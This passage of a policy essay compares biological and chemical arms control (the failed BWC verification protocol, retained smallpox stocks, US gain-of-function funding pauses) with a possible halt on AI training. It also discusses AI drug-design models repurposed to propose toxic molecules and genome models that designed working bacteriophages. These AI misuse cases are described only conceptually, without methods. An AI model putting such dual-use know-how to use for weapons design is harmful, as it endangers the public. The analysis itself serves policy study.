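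American chemical companies had faced the same questions a few years earlier over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and subjects commercial plants to routine inspection. The companies accepted the convention and helped write its rules on managed access, and the BWC negotiators put nearly identical rules into their own draft.

The chemical treaty was easier to enforce, so inspections added more security than they could in biology. Mahley pointed out that companies make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, and that toxic and corrosive materials require recognisable equipment. States could therefore declare all of these plants, and any undeclared plant that investigators found would itself be suspicious.

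Biological secrets are also easier to steal. According to a 1999 bill in Congress, a single bacterial strain could represent a large proportion of a company's investment, and losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. A thief needs only a trace of a strain to grow more of it. The files that hold an AI model's weights are similarly vulnerable to theft, and a developer facing inspections under a training halt would have similar reasons to resist them.

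American chemical exporters also had a commercial reason to want their government to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable incentive.

PhRMA had accepted two of the protocol's three main elements, but the American government rejected all three, so industry pressure cannot fully explain the decision. Some people in the industry also thought inspectors could do useful work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, later brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers, who drew up detailed plans for trial inspections.

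### The case for an imperfect protocol

Supporters of the draft agreed that random visits would seldom find a weapon. They expected the three measures together to deter cheating by making governments less sure they could keep a programme secret. A state with a hidden programme would have to lie in its declarations every year, train staff to repeat the lie to visitors, and worry that a defector or a satellite photograph would lead to an investigation. If it blocked the inspectors, other governments would have more reason to suspect it. *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001), by the British specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims, defended the draft as an effective strengthening of the treaty.

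Some Americans with experience of the treaty agreed. James Leonard, a former ambassador who had worked on the original BWC negotiations, appeared at the July 2001 congressional hearing where Mahley gave his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Leonard acknowledged that the draft was clearly imperfect but argued that completing it would still make the United States safer. The draft's critics also had to explain what would replace it, but Mahley promised "other ideas and different approaches" without proposing another system of inspection.

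The United States was partly responsible for the weaknesses it complained about. American officials objected that inspectors would see too little, after arguing for years for limits on what inspectors could see. Mahley acknowledged that the section on biodefense included several elements his government had demanded.

The best reply to the supporters is that inspections could have given false reassurance. A government that hid its weapons work well could have cited a series of uneventful visits as proof of innocence, while other countries wasted effort on questions about harmless laboratories. Some analysts have also argued that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because several governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

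Iraq provides some evidence for both sides. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted, yet Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995. But the inspectors helped force the admission by tracing imports of microbial growth material far beyond what Iraqi hospitals could have used, so persistent inspectors can evidently expose a large programme. A few short visits each year would probably have achieved much less, though perhaps enough to make a programme on the scale of Biopreparat harder to run.

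### The secret projects and the anthrax letters

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Defense Department had built a small germ-production plant from equipment anyone could buy and had run it with harmless microbes, to learn whether terrorists or a small state could do the same unnoticed. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb without filling them with live agents. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

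The government maintained that all three were defensive and therefore lawful. Critics focused on the bomb, because the BWC allows biological agents for protective purposes but makes no such exception in its ban on weapons and means of delivery. Defenders of the project answered that the treaty bans only devices "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and that a copy built for a defensive test has no such purpose. Clinton administration officials had disagreed with each other over this reading. The question remains unsettled because the treaty has no body that could rule on it.

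Critics also noted that the United States had left the projects out of the annual reports on biodefense that BWC members had agreed to exchange. American officials would probably have treated a germ bomb in an Iraqi or Russian laboratory as proof of a violation, whatever the explanation. Projects like these would also have strengthened the old Soviet suspicion that the United States was cheating.

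According to the newspaper, Bush administration officials called the need to keep such work secret a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. This is better evidence of what the government valued than Mahley's speech, in which he put the protocol's ineffectiveness first. The germ-production plant is especially revealing because its purpose was to measure what terrorists could do. The government wanted to build this capability itself, in secret, because it feared terrorists having it.

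Later that month, just after the attacks of 11 September, somebody began posting anthrax letters, first to American news organisations and in October to two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Thousands took antibiotics as a precaution, and congressional offices closed for decontamination. Many Americans already expected more terrorism, and the letters made the danger from a small biological attack obvious to the public for the first time.

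The United States did not return to the protocol, though it had its strongest reason yet to do so if a shared fear of terrorists leads states to accept limits. In November 2001, American officials restated their opposition, arguing that the draft could make biological defences less effective and would expose drug companies, according to BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001). In December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The treaty's review conference then suspended its work for a year.

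The anthrax letters gave the government reasons to protect its laboratories from outside scrutiny. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion to buy medical countermeasures such as new vaccines. In the payoff model, fear of terrorism raises R, the expected loss that a limit could prevent. It also raises V, because a frightened country values its defences more. If both double, the condition s > 1 − V/R does not change, and the country is no closer to giving up the capability.

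The United States did accept limits at home through a 2002 law that required laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register with the government and submit their staff to security checks. The FBI later concluded that a lone attacker with legitimate access had sent the anthrax letters. The protocol would have offered little protection against such a person. Restricting access addressed that threat more directly, although the expansion of biodefense also increased the number of people with access to dangerous agents.

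### Resolution 1540

The United States took a similar approach abroad. By early 2004 investigators had exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology to several countries. American diplomats wanted every government to close the legal gaps that had let such traders operate. On 28 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and binds all UN members.

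The resolution forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain these weapons. Each state must also make it a crime for such actors to produce, acquire or use them, and must secure dangerous materials, guard its borders and control exports. A Security Council committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that lack the money or expertise to comply, but it has no inspectors.

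The resolution defines a "non-state actor" as a person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of any state. If two scientists did identical work with the same bacterium and only one had government authorisation, the other would be a non-state actor. The resolution also states that it does not change states' rights or duties under the BWC or the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, so a government with a secret biodefense project had no new obligation to declare it, limit it or let anyone see it.

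Resolution 1540 is strong evidence for the first step in the argument for a halt, that rival states want to keep these weapons from terrorists. The United States, Russia, China and Pakistan all voted for it, and the Security Council has since extended the committee's work to 2032. The resolution took months to negotiate, while diplomats had spent more than six years on the protocol. But the comparison is less encouraging for the second step. The resolution required countries to pass laws and guard laboratories, which costs money and which some have been slow to do, though it did not require any government to give up a capability it wanted for itself. That may explain the speed of the agreement as much as the shared fear of terrorists getting these weapons does.

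### BWC verification since 2025

For more than two decades the United States avoided serious talks on verifying the BWC. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening.

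The government gave few details of its idea. It published no plan, and its officials did not present the idea at length to other members until 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and detect outbreaks early. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a sceptical veteran of BWC meetings, DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

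A system that searched published research, trade records and declarations for inconsistencies would avoid one of the objections raised in 2001, because no inspector would have to enter a drug company's plant. It might also make the enormous number of facilities easier to monitor. It would still have trouble determining what a facility's work was for, and a government could keep its most sensitive projects out of the records it searched. Other states would also have to trust whoever built the system.

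The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, praised the idea warmly, according to Responsible Statecraft. But on the day of the American event in Geneva, Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting of BWC members from three days to one. In September 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax, and in the same message questioned the purpose of other states' military biological work abroad. Russia's own military laboratories remain closed to foreign inspectors, so its support for a protocol is little evidence of what it would let inspectors see.

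The formal talks take place in a working group that BWC members created in 2022, and any member can block its decisions. Its draft report would set up another group to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, including most of the passages on what the verification talks would cover.

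Members disagree about export controls, as they did in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute between countries that want easier access to biological materials and technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse sales. Delegates have one final session, on 7–11 December 2026, to settle this and the other open questions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the working group, warned them in August that the process could implode if they failed. If they succeed, a review conference in 2027 will consider the report, and the new group can then begin to discuss what kind of verification to negotiate.

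## Smallpox stocks that were kept and virus research that was paused

The United States has made different decisions about whether to continue the most dangerous parts of its biodefense work. It kept its stock of smallpox virus through decades of international plans to destroy it. But in 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and in 2025 it stopped funding many more.

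### The two smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). A global vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, declared the disease eradicated. The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who caught it in 1978 in a building that housed a laboratory working on the virus.

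Over the next few years laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised repositories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a Siberian institute that had belonged to Biopreparat.

Eradication made the virus more useful to an attacker because countries stopped routine vaccination, so most younger people have no immunity. Smallpox also spreads from person to person, unlike anthrax. Terrorists would gain a great deal from a sample but would have trouble finding one if the two repositories held the only virus left and guarded it well.

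WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO dropped that date under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted the virus for research in case the disease returned. In 1996 the Assembly chose June 1999 instead. As that date approached, it allowed the two countries to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest.

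In 1990 the US health secretary offered to destroy the American stock once scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, but in April 1999 President Bill Clinton decided to keep it. An expert committee of the Institute of Medicine had just concluded that scientists would need live virus, above all to develop antiviral drugs. Alibek had also described a Soviet programme that made smallpox into a weapon, and American intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq and North Korea had samples, so there might be virus outside the two official stocks.

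In November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, the George W. Bush administration announced that it would keep the virus until scientists had developed better vaccines and drugs. It also set out to buy enough vaccine for every American. The World Health Assembly gave way the following May. Its resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) let both countries keep their stocks for further research and left the date of destruction open.

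### How fear of terrorists raised the value of the virus

Destroying the official stocks would do nothing about a hidden one. Let q be the probability that terrorists or a hostile state secretly hold smallpox, and B the value, if they do, of the medical countermeasures that research on live virus would add. The benefit of keeping the virus, V, is then qB. The loss that destruction could prevent, R, covers only theft and accidents at the repositories themselves, and good security already removes a share s of it. Keeping the virus is better when

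qB > (1 − s)R.

With the invented values B = 20, R = 2 and s = 0.5, keeping the virus is worthwhile if q is above 5 percent. An official who put q at 3 percent in the summer of 2001 and at 10 percent that November would have switched from wanting the virus destroyed to wanting it kept, without learning anything new about Atlanta or Vector.

The attacks may also have made theft seem more likely, which would raise R. But the American government could reduce the risk of theft by posting more guards in Atlanta, while it could do nothing about virus in a freezer it had never found. Greater fear of terrorists was therefore a reason to keep the virus, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for a halt.

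It is less clear that B was as large as American officials assumed. American regulators approved a first smallpox drug in 2018 and a second in 2021. There were no patients to test them on, so the regulators relied mainly on animals infected with related viruses. Smallpox vaccine is also made from a related virus. Work with live smallpox virus gave some reassurance that the products would stop smallpox itself, but it was a smaller part of the evidence than the 1999 debate suggested. As for q, the American teams that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no smallpox.

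Many countries also used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related and usually milder disease, according to a WHO report quoted in *Smallpox eradication*, notes by the health activist network People's Health Movement.

### The case for destruction

Opponents of keeping the virus point first to past accidents. Parker died even though the Birmingham laboratory was part of a leading medical school. In 2019 a gas explosion damaged a building at Vector, although Russian officials denied that it had endangered any virus. An escape in either country could spread worldwide, including to countries that get no benefit from the research and have no say in how the virus is secured.

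They also argue that the research has largely achieved its aims. Scientists have sequenced many strains, and countries have vaccine stockpiles and two drugs. If a programme's scientists can always find one more useful experiment, they will never recommend closing it.

Donald Henderson, the American doctor who had led the eradication campaign, argued that once the official stocks were gone, the world could treat possession of the virus as a crime against humanity. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, such a ban would apply whatever the holder's purpose, so a single vial would be enough to prove a violation.

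Even if the known stocks were destroyed, nobody could confirm that the last vial was gone. Scientists have also learned to build viruses from synthetic DNA, and in 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of a close relative of smallpox. Those who want to destroy the stocks cite this result to argue that researchers could recreate the virus in an emergency, so nobody needs to store it. Those who want to keep them reply that an attacker could eventually do the same, so destruction would not remove the threat and defenders should go on preparing. The second argument seems to support having countermeasures more strongly than it supports keeping the virus.

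### Where the Assembly stands

The Assembly has never withdrawn its commitment to destruction. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report by its director-general, the Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions in 2011 after reviewing the research. But members could not agree on a date for destruction that year. MyJoyOnline reported at the time that the United States and Russia backed a plan to revisit the question after five years, Iran led the opposition, and members postponed the matter for three. Later sessions did not set a date either. When WHO's Executive Board prepared for the 2024 session, its members mostly asked for continued information about the virus and regular inspections of the repositories.

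The United States and Russia both kept the smallpox virus, a capability that most of the world could not have, and they agreed on this despite their rivalry. Each had reason to fear being the only one to give up the virus. The American government knew what Vector had once worked on, and Russian officials were suspicious of American biodefense. Each also openly wanted the virus for its own research. Because both feared smallpox in the wrong hands, they agreed to keep it from everyone else.

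The arrangement is a strict form of restricted access. A WHO committee, first convened in 1999, oversees all research with live smallpox virus and the inspections of both repositories, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspects each repository every two years and has published a report on its latest visit to Atlanta, from 27 April to 1 May 2026.

The United States thus allows foreign inspectors into one laboratory, in Atlanta, although in 2001 it refused to accept such visits at thousands of sites. The Atlanta inspection is easier to accept because everybody already knows what the laboratory holds and no drug company has to open its plant. The inspectors check whether staff handle the virus safely and keep it secure, and they don't have to work out what the research is for.

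### The funding pause of 2014

In July 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s while clearing out a storage room on the Bethesda, Maryland, campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. That summer CDC staff also admitted mishandling anthrax and a dangerous strain of influenza.

These accidents revived a dispute about gain-of-function research, which includes any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most such work is harmless. The dispute concerned the small part in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or more contagious. In 2011 two teams funded by the NIH had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether this might happen naturally. Critics feared that the virus might escape, or that publishing the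 work would show an attacker how to do the same.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new funding for studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious among mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites recent accidents at government laboratories as the reason for reassessing this research. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* adds that officials asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. Studies of naturally occurring strains could continue unless researchers had reason to expect them to produce a more dangerous virus.

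In a statement reprinted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, NIH said the paused studies helped scientists judge which new viruses might cause a pandemic and helped governments prepare. It promised that the pause would last only until advisers had assessed the risks and benefits. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the 2011 teams, told NPR (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about the experiments already under way.

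An agency could also exempt research it considered urgent for public health or national security. According to press reports, NIH stopped 21 projects at first and let 10 of them resume before the pause ended. The exempted work included studies to develop laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments.

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review system. NIH now had to refer a proposal to a department panel if NIH expected the work to produce a more dangerous version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel weighed the benefits, the risks and any safer way of getting the same answer before NIH decided on funding. Work to track natural outbreaks or produce vaccines generally did not need this review. Very few proposals reached the panel, and critics took that as a sign that NIH was interpreting the rule too narrowly.

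So the pause led to permanently restricted access, not a ban. The government considered V high enough to justify some of the research, and reviewers would decide which projects to allow.

### The 2025 order

The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject much more political. Some scientists and many politicians suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, which had received American research money. The Biden administration wrote a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it.

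The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, covers any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it evade a vaccine or changing which species it infects. The research must also be capable of causing significant harm to society. The order ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended funding for such work elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days.

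One of the seven outcomes covered by the funding pause is recreating an eradicated agent. The US government stopped funding research that might recreate a virus like smallpox, but it kept its stock of smallpox virus in Atlanta.

NIH carried out the order more strictly than it had the 2014 pause. The order allowed agency heads to make exceptions if they reported them to the White House, but NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, that it would accept no requests for exceptions. It terminated projects in the foreign countries the order described and suspended the rest. It also gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own work for anything it had missed.

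The breadth of the definition caused trouble almost at once. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might be covered, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, objected that the list now included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. The group argued that some of these studies aimed to weaken the bacterium.

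In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting the suspension of dozens of grants and warning that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. The society has an interest in its members' grants, but the tuberculosis dispute suggests that its objection was partly right, since NIH had stopped work before deciding whether the work met the definition.

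### The policy of July 2026

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. In "potential" cases, where scientists think an experiment could produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent board must review the experiment, and the scientists must change the plan to keep it outside the prohibited category.

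The policy gives biodefense special treatment. It does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures against bioterrorism, and a footnote directs reviewers to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. Agency heads can also request a faster review, completed within 30 days, for research that is critical to national security and whose expected benefits exceed its risks. This speeds up the decision but does not formally exempt the research from the ban. Much will depend on how the board interprets "dangerous" when a defence agency wants a quick answer.

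Critics think the policy still gives up too much. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, quotes an ASM statement that closing down several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against dangerous gain-of-function research, supports the policy. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges its opponents to name one case in which such research, as opposed to the ordinary kind, helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He also considers altered bird flu viruses the sort of thing a weapons programme might make.

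His challenge is a fair test of V, and a government that thinks V is close to zero for these experiments would expect to lose little by banning them. ASM's strongest evidence is about projects such as the tuberculosis studies, which Wain-Hobson would probably not call dangerous. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the value of the most extreme experiments than about whether officials can ban them without stopping many others.

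By late 2026 the government had done less than the word "prohibits" suggests. It had ended or suspended grants, but NIH did not yet have a working system for sorting them. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that flagged projects would stay paused until the board and the guidance were in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries as late as 16 November, still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the projects as paused. By then, some scientists had waited about 17 months to learn whether their work was allowed.

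The order's call for better screening of synthetic DNA purchases was further along. Screening can help catch a buyer with no legitimate reason to want part of a pathogen. On 13 November NIH told the researchers it funds that, by 13 July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new screening rules. This limits what outsiders can get but hardly restricts government laboratories.

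### Restraint without a rival

The American pauses look irrational in the payoff model, where a second leaky programme adds nothing to the danger from the first. If foreign laboratories are certain to continue (p = 1), a country that stops is no safer and loses the value of its research. Yet the United States stopped funding the work in 2014 without asking any other government to do the same.

Each laboratory that handles a dangerous virus adds to the chance of an escape, so closing one reduces the risk even if all the others stay open. The 2014 pause in virus research followed accidents in American laboratories, and American officials could reduce that danger alone. Theft of an AI model is different, because a terrorist who cannot get one country's model can still try to get a rival's. A halt meant to keep AI capabilities from terrorists therefore depends much more on what the rival does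 than a halt meant to prevent laboratory accidents does.

The pauses were also easy to impose because the government funded the research. A scientist whose grant stops has to comply or find other money, and a university that breaks the 2026 policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Officials had less power over private work. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves this to a working group and states that stopping all such research would need new legislation. Private companies pay for most of the training of advanced AI models, so a government could not halt it by withholding grants. It would have to pass and enforce a law against some of the country's largest companies, or use emergency powers, before it could promise a rival that training would stop.

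The 2014 pause affected a few dozen projects at most and left the rest of virology alone, so V was small. The 2025 order was broader, and scientists soon complained about losing work on tuberculosis. A halt to AI training would be broader still, and the losses would extend beyond biology.

Exemptions also helped in 2014, but they would be harder to verify between rivals. When NIH let a MERS project continue, it was funding the work and could ask to see the data. If China exempted a military laboratory from a joint halt, citing biodefense, American officials would have to trust that the work was defensive or demand access that China would probably refuse. The same problem weakened the BWC, and draft agreements to halt AI also contain exemptions. But without exemptions, each state would have to give up the countermeasure research that both Washington and Moscow insisted on keeping for smallpox.

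NIH's refusal of exceptions in 2025 shows that a government can impose a broad pause on its own researchers despite their objections. ASM could object by letter but could not resume the experiments, whereas a rival state could do so without announcing it. The American policy denies funding to foreign rivals and "encourages global cessation" of the dangerous research, but China can continue with its own money. The American ban applies whether or not China stops.

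The 2026 policy is more lenient toward AI than toward laboratory work. Scientists may use federal money to build computational models of biology and to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet.

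## Drug-design models that can also design toxins

Much new medicine now starts on a computer, with drug companies using AI to propose molecules and predict their effects in the body. The American research policy of July 2026 leaves this computational work largely unrestricted. Some of the predictions would be as useful for making poisons as for making medicines. If a country cannot keep them from poisoners without also losing their medical use, then V, the benefit it would give up, includes part of the value of its drug industry.

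### The toxicity demonstration of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked it to give a conference talk on how people might misuse technology like its own. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reproduces part of the resulting paper in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In that excerpt, he, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors admit that they had never thought about misuse and call themselves naive.

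One company's drug-design software proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted would be toxic. For a talk, the company's researchers changed it to look for toxic molecules instead. Running on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in less than six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

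The authors withheld details of their approach, the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut it further. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where co-author Filippa Lentzos worked, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

Drug companies need models that predict toxicity because a molecule that stops a disease may also damage the liver or disturb the heartbeat. Making thousands of candidates and testing each one in animals would be too expensive, so a company trains a model on the results of earlier tests and uses its predictions to discard the most dangerous candidates first. The model in effect ranks molecules from safe to deadly, so anyone who has the ranking can also use it to pick out the deadliest ones.

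The demonstration produced a list of molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug research, points out that nobody made any of them. The toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. An attacker would still have had to learn how to make one, survive making it, store it and spread it among the victims, and the software helped with none of this. The same review notes that proposing molecules takes almost no resources compared with checking them, so the length of the list is weak evidence of danger.

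An early sceptic, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. Aum Shinrikyo's experience supports him. The cult used a nerve agent that chemists had known since the 1930s, but struggled to produce and spread it. A new molecule would have solved neither problem. A government laboratory that can make and test chemicals would gain more from a list of new toxic molecules than a cult would, although the argument for a halt assumes the opposite.

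### What governments did with the warning

According to Ekins, White House officials contacted him in March 2022, the month the paper appeared. The Australia Group had him speak in Paris in June, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, invited him in August. The FBI also phoned him, and companies, research institutes and American government organisations asked about working together. He does not mention any government telling the company to stop.

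Ekins and his co-authors later published ten recommendations for preventing AI from creating chemical threats. Several would restrict access, for example by putting new users on a waiting list or keeping a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can control its use. Ekins also asks whether somebody would use restrictions on AI as "a broader attack on science". He runs a company that sells this kind of work, but tuberculosis researchers whose grants the NIH paused in 2025 have made similar complaints.

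Researchers have learned less about the chemical danger since 2022 than the publicity might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. Laws and treaty obligations also make it difficult to test whether AI-designed toxins work, so it remains unclear how many of the 40,000 molecules would be as poisonous as the model predicted.

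The fullest official response to the demonstration came four years later in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The advisers accept that people with little formal training in chemistry could misuse models that screen medicines for safety. They recommend that the organisation track companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities.

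They also want the organisation to use such tools itself. Thousands of chemicals resemble known warfare agents but fall outside current controls, and AI could help inspectors predict which are dangerous and how to detect them. In 2020 the treaty's members added four new entries to its strictest list of chemicals, and very little is publicly known about them. Predictions could give inspectors a first idea of whether their protective equipment would work.

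China hosted one of the advisers' meetings in Shanghai, and the United States and the European Union helped pay for the project. So governments that compete in AI supported an inquiry that concluded the ban's enforcers need some of the same dangerous capabilities. This is mild evidence about what those governments would accept, because the advisers served as experts, not government representatives, and the report isn't binding.

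### Viruses designed by a genome model

Biologists have since gone further than chemists by building what an AI model designed. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text, and it can generate new sequences. The best-known models are Evo and its successor Evo 2, which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California helped develop. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA spanning all the main branches of life. McCarty notes in *AI-Designed Phages* that nobody had built or tested Evo 2's first designs for whole genomes.

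In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in *Science* on 6 August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the first working complete genomes designed by genome language models. The team took a small, well-studied bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) as its template, had the models write new versions of the whole genome, and selected the most promising by computer. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the researchers then synthesised nearly 300 designs and recovered 16 working viruses.

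The medical aim is to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Phages can kill such bacteria, but the bacteria may evolve resistance to them too, so doctors want a varied supply. A mixture of several of the team's new phages overcame *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the original template, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. The tests were done in laboratory cultures, and nobody has yet treated a patient with these viruses. CAS adds that longer genomes will be harder, because the number of designs to build and test grows much faster than the cost of computing.

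As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data. This removed some of the most worrying material without preventing the phage work, which produced a medically interesting result. The safeguard is limited because other researchers have shown that further training can partly restore what the developers left out.

A virus that infects bacteria is also very different from one that infects people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no published case in which scientists used AI to design a new human pathogen and then showed that it worked. The review treats predicting a protein's shape, designing a gene, building a viable virus and producing a dangerous one as separate achievements. A virus with a highly unusual genome can still be harmless, since to cause an epidemic it must also multiply well in people and spread between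 them. Some AI-designed viruses may also be only modestly novel. One study the review cites found that Evo 2's working phages stayed close to known sequences, although its authors did not think this removed the safety concern.

### What AI has added to medicine so far

Drug research has become steadily less productive, which explains much of the hope that companies and governments place in AI. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites an estimate that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2012, a roughly hundredfold fall in total.

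The clearest practical success was finding a new use for an old drug. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search existing medical literature and data, and within 48 hours it identified an arthritis medicine as a possible treatment, according to the OPCW. Regulators later approved the medicine for some hospital patients.

It takes longer to show that a new molecule works. Several AI-designed molecules have reached phase 2 trials, which begin to test whether a drug is effective. In one respect, the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to choose both the molecule and the protein it attacks. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes its trial, in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity improved in patients on the higher dose and declined in those on the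 placebo. But the trial mainly tested safety, and 71 patients are too few to establish whether the drug works.

The review also discusses an analysis of about sixty molecules in clinical development at companies built around AI. Of the molecules that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, 80 to 90 percent succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. At those rates, 32 to 36 of every 100 molecules entering trials would pass both phases.

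The figures come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Few of the molecules had completed the phases the analysts counted, companies publicise their successes more readily than their failures, and AI firms have tended to choose diseases whose biology is already well understood. If the pattern holds, AI has so far helped most with making molecules that are safe in the body, and has done little to show which biological target will cure the patient. Making safe molecules involves predicting toxicity, so the best-supported medical benefit may depend on the same ability that the 2022 demonstration reversed to design toxins.

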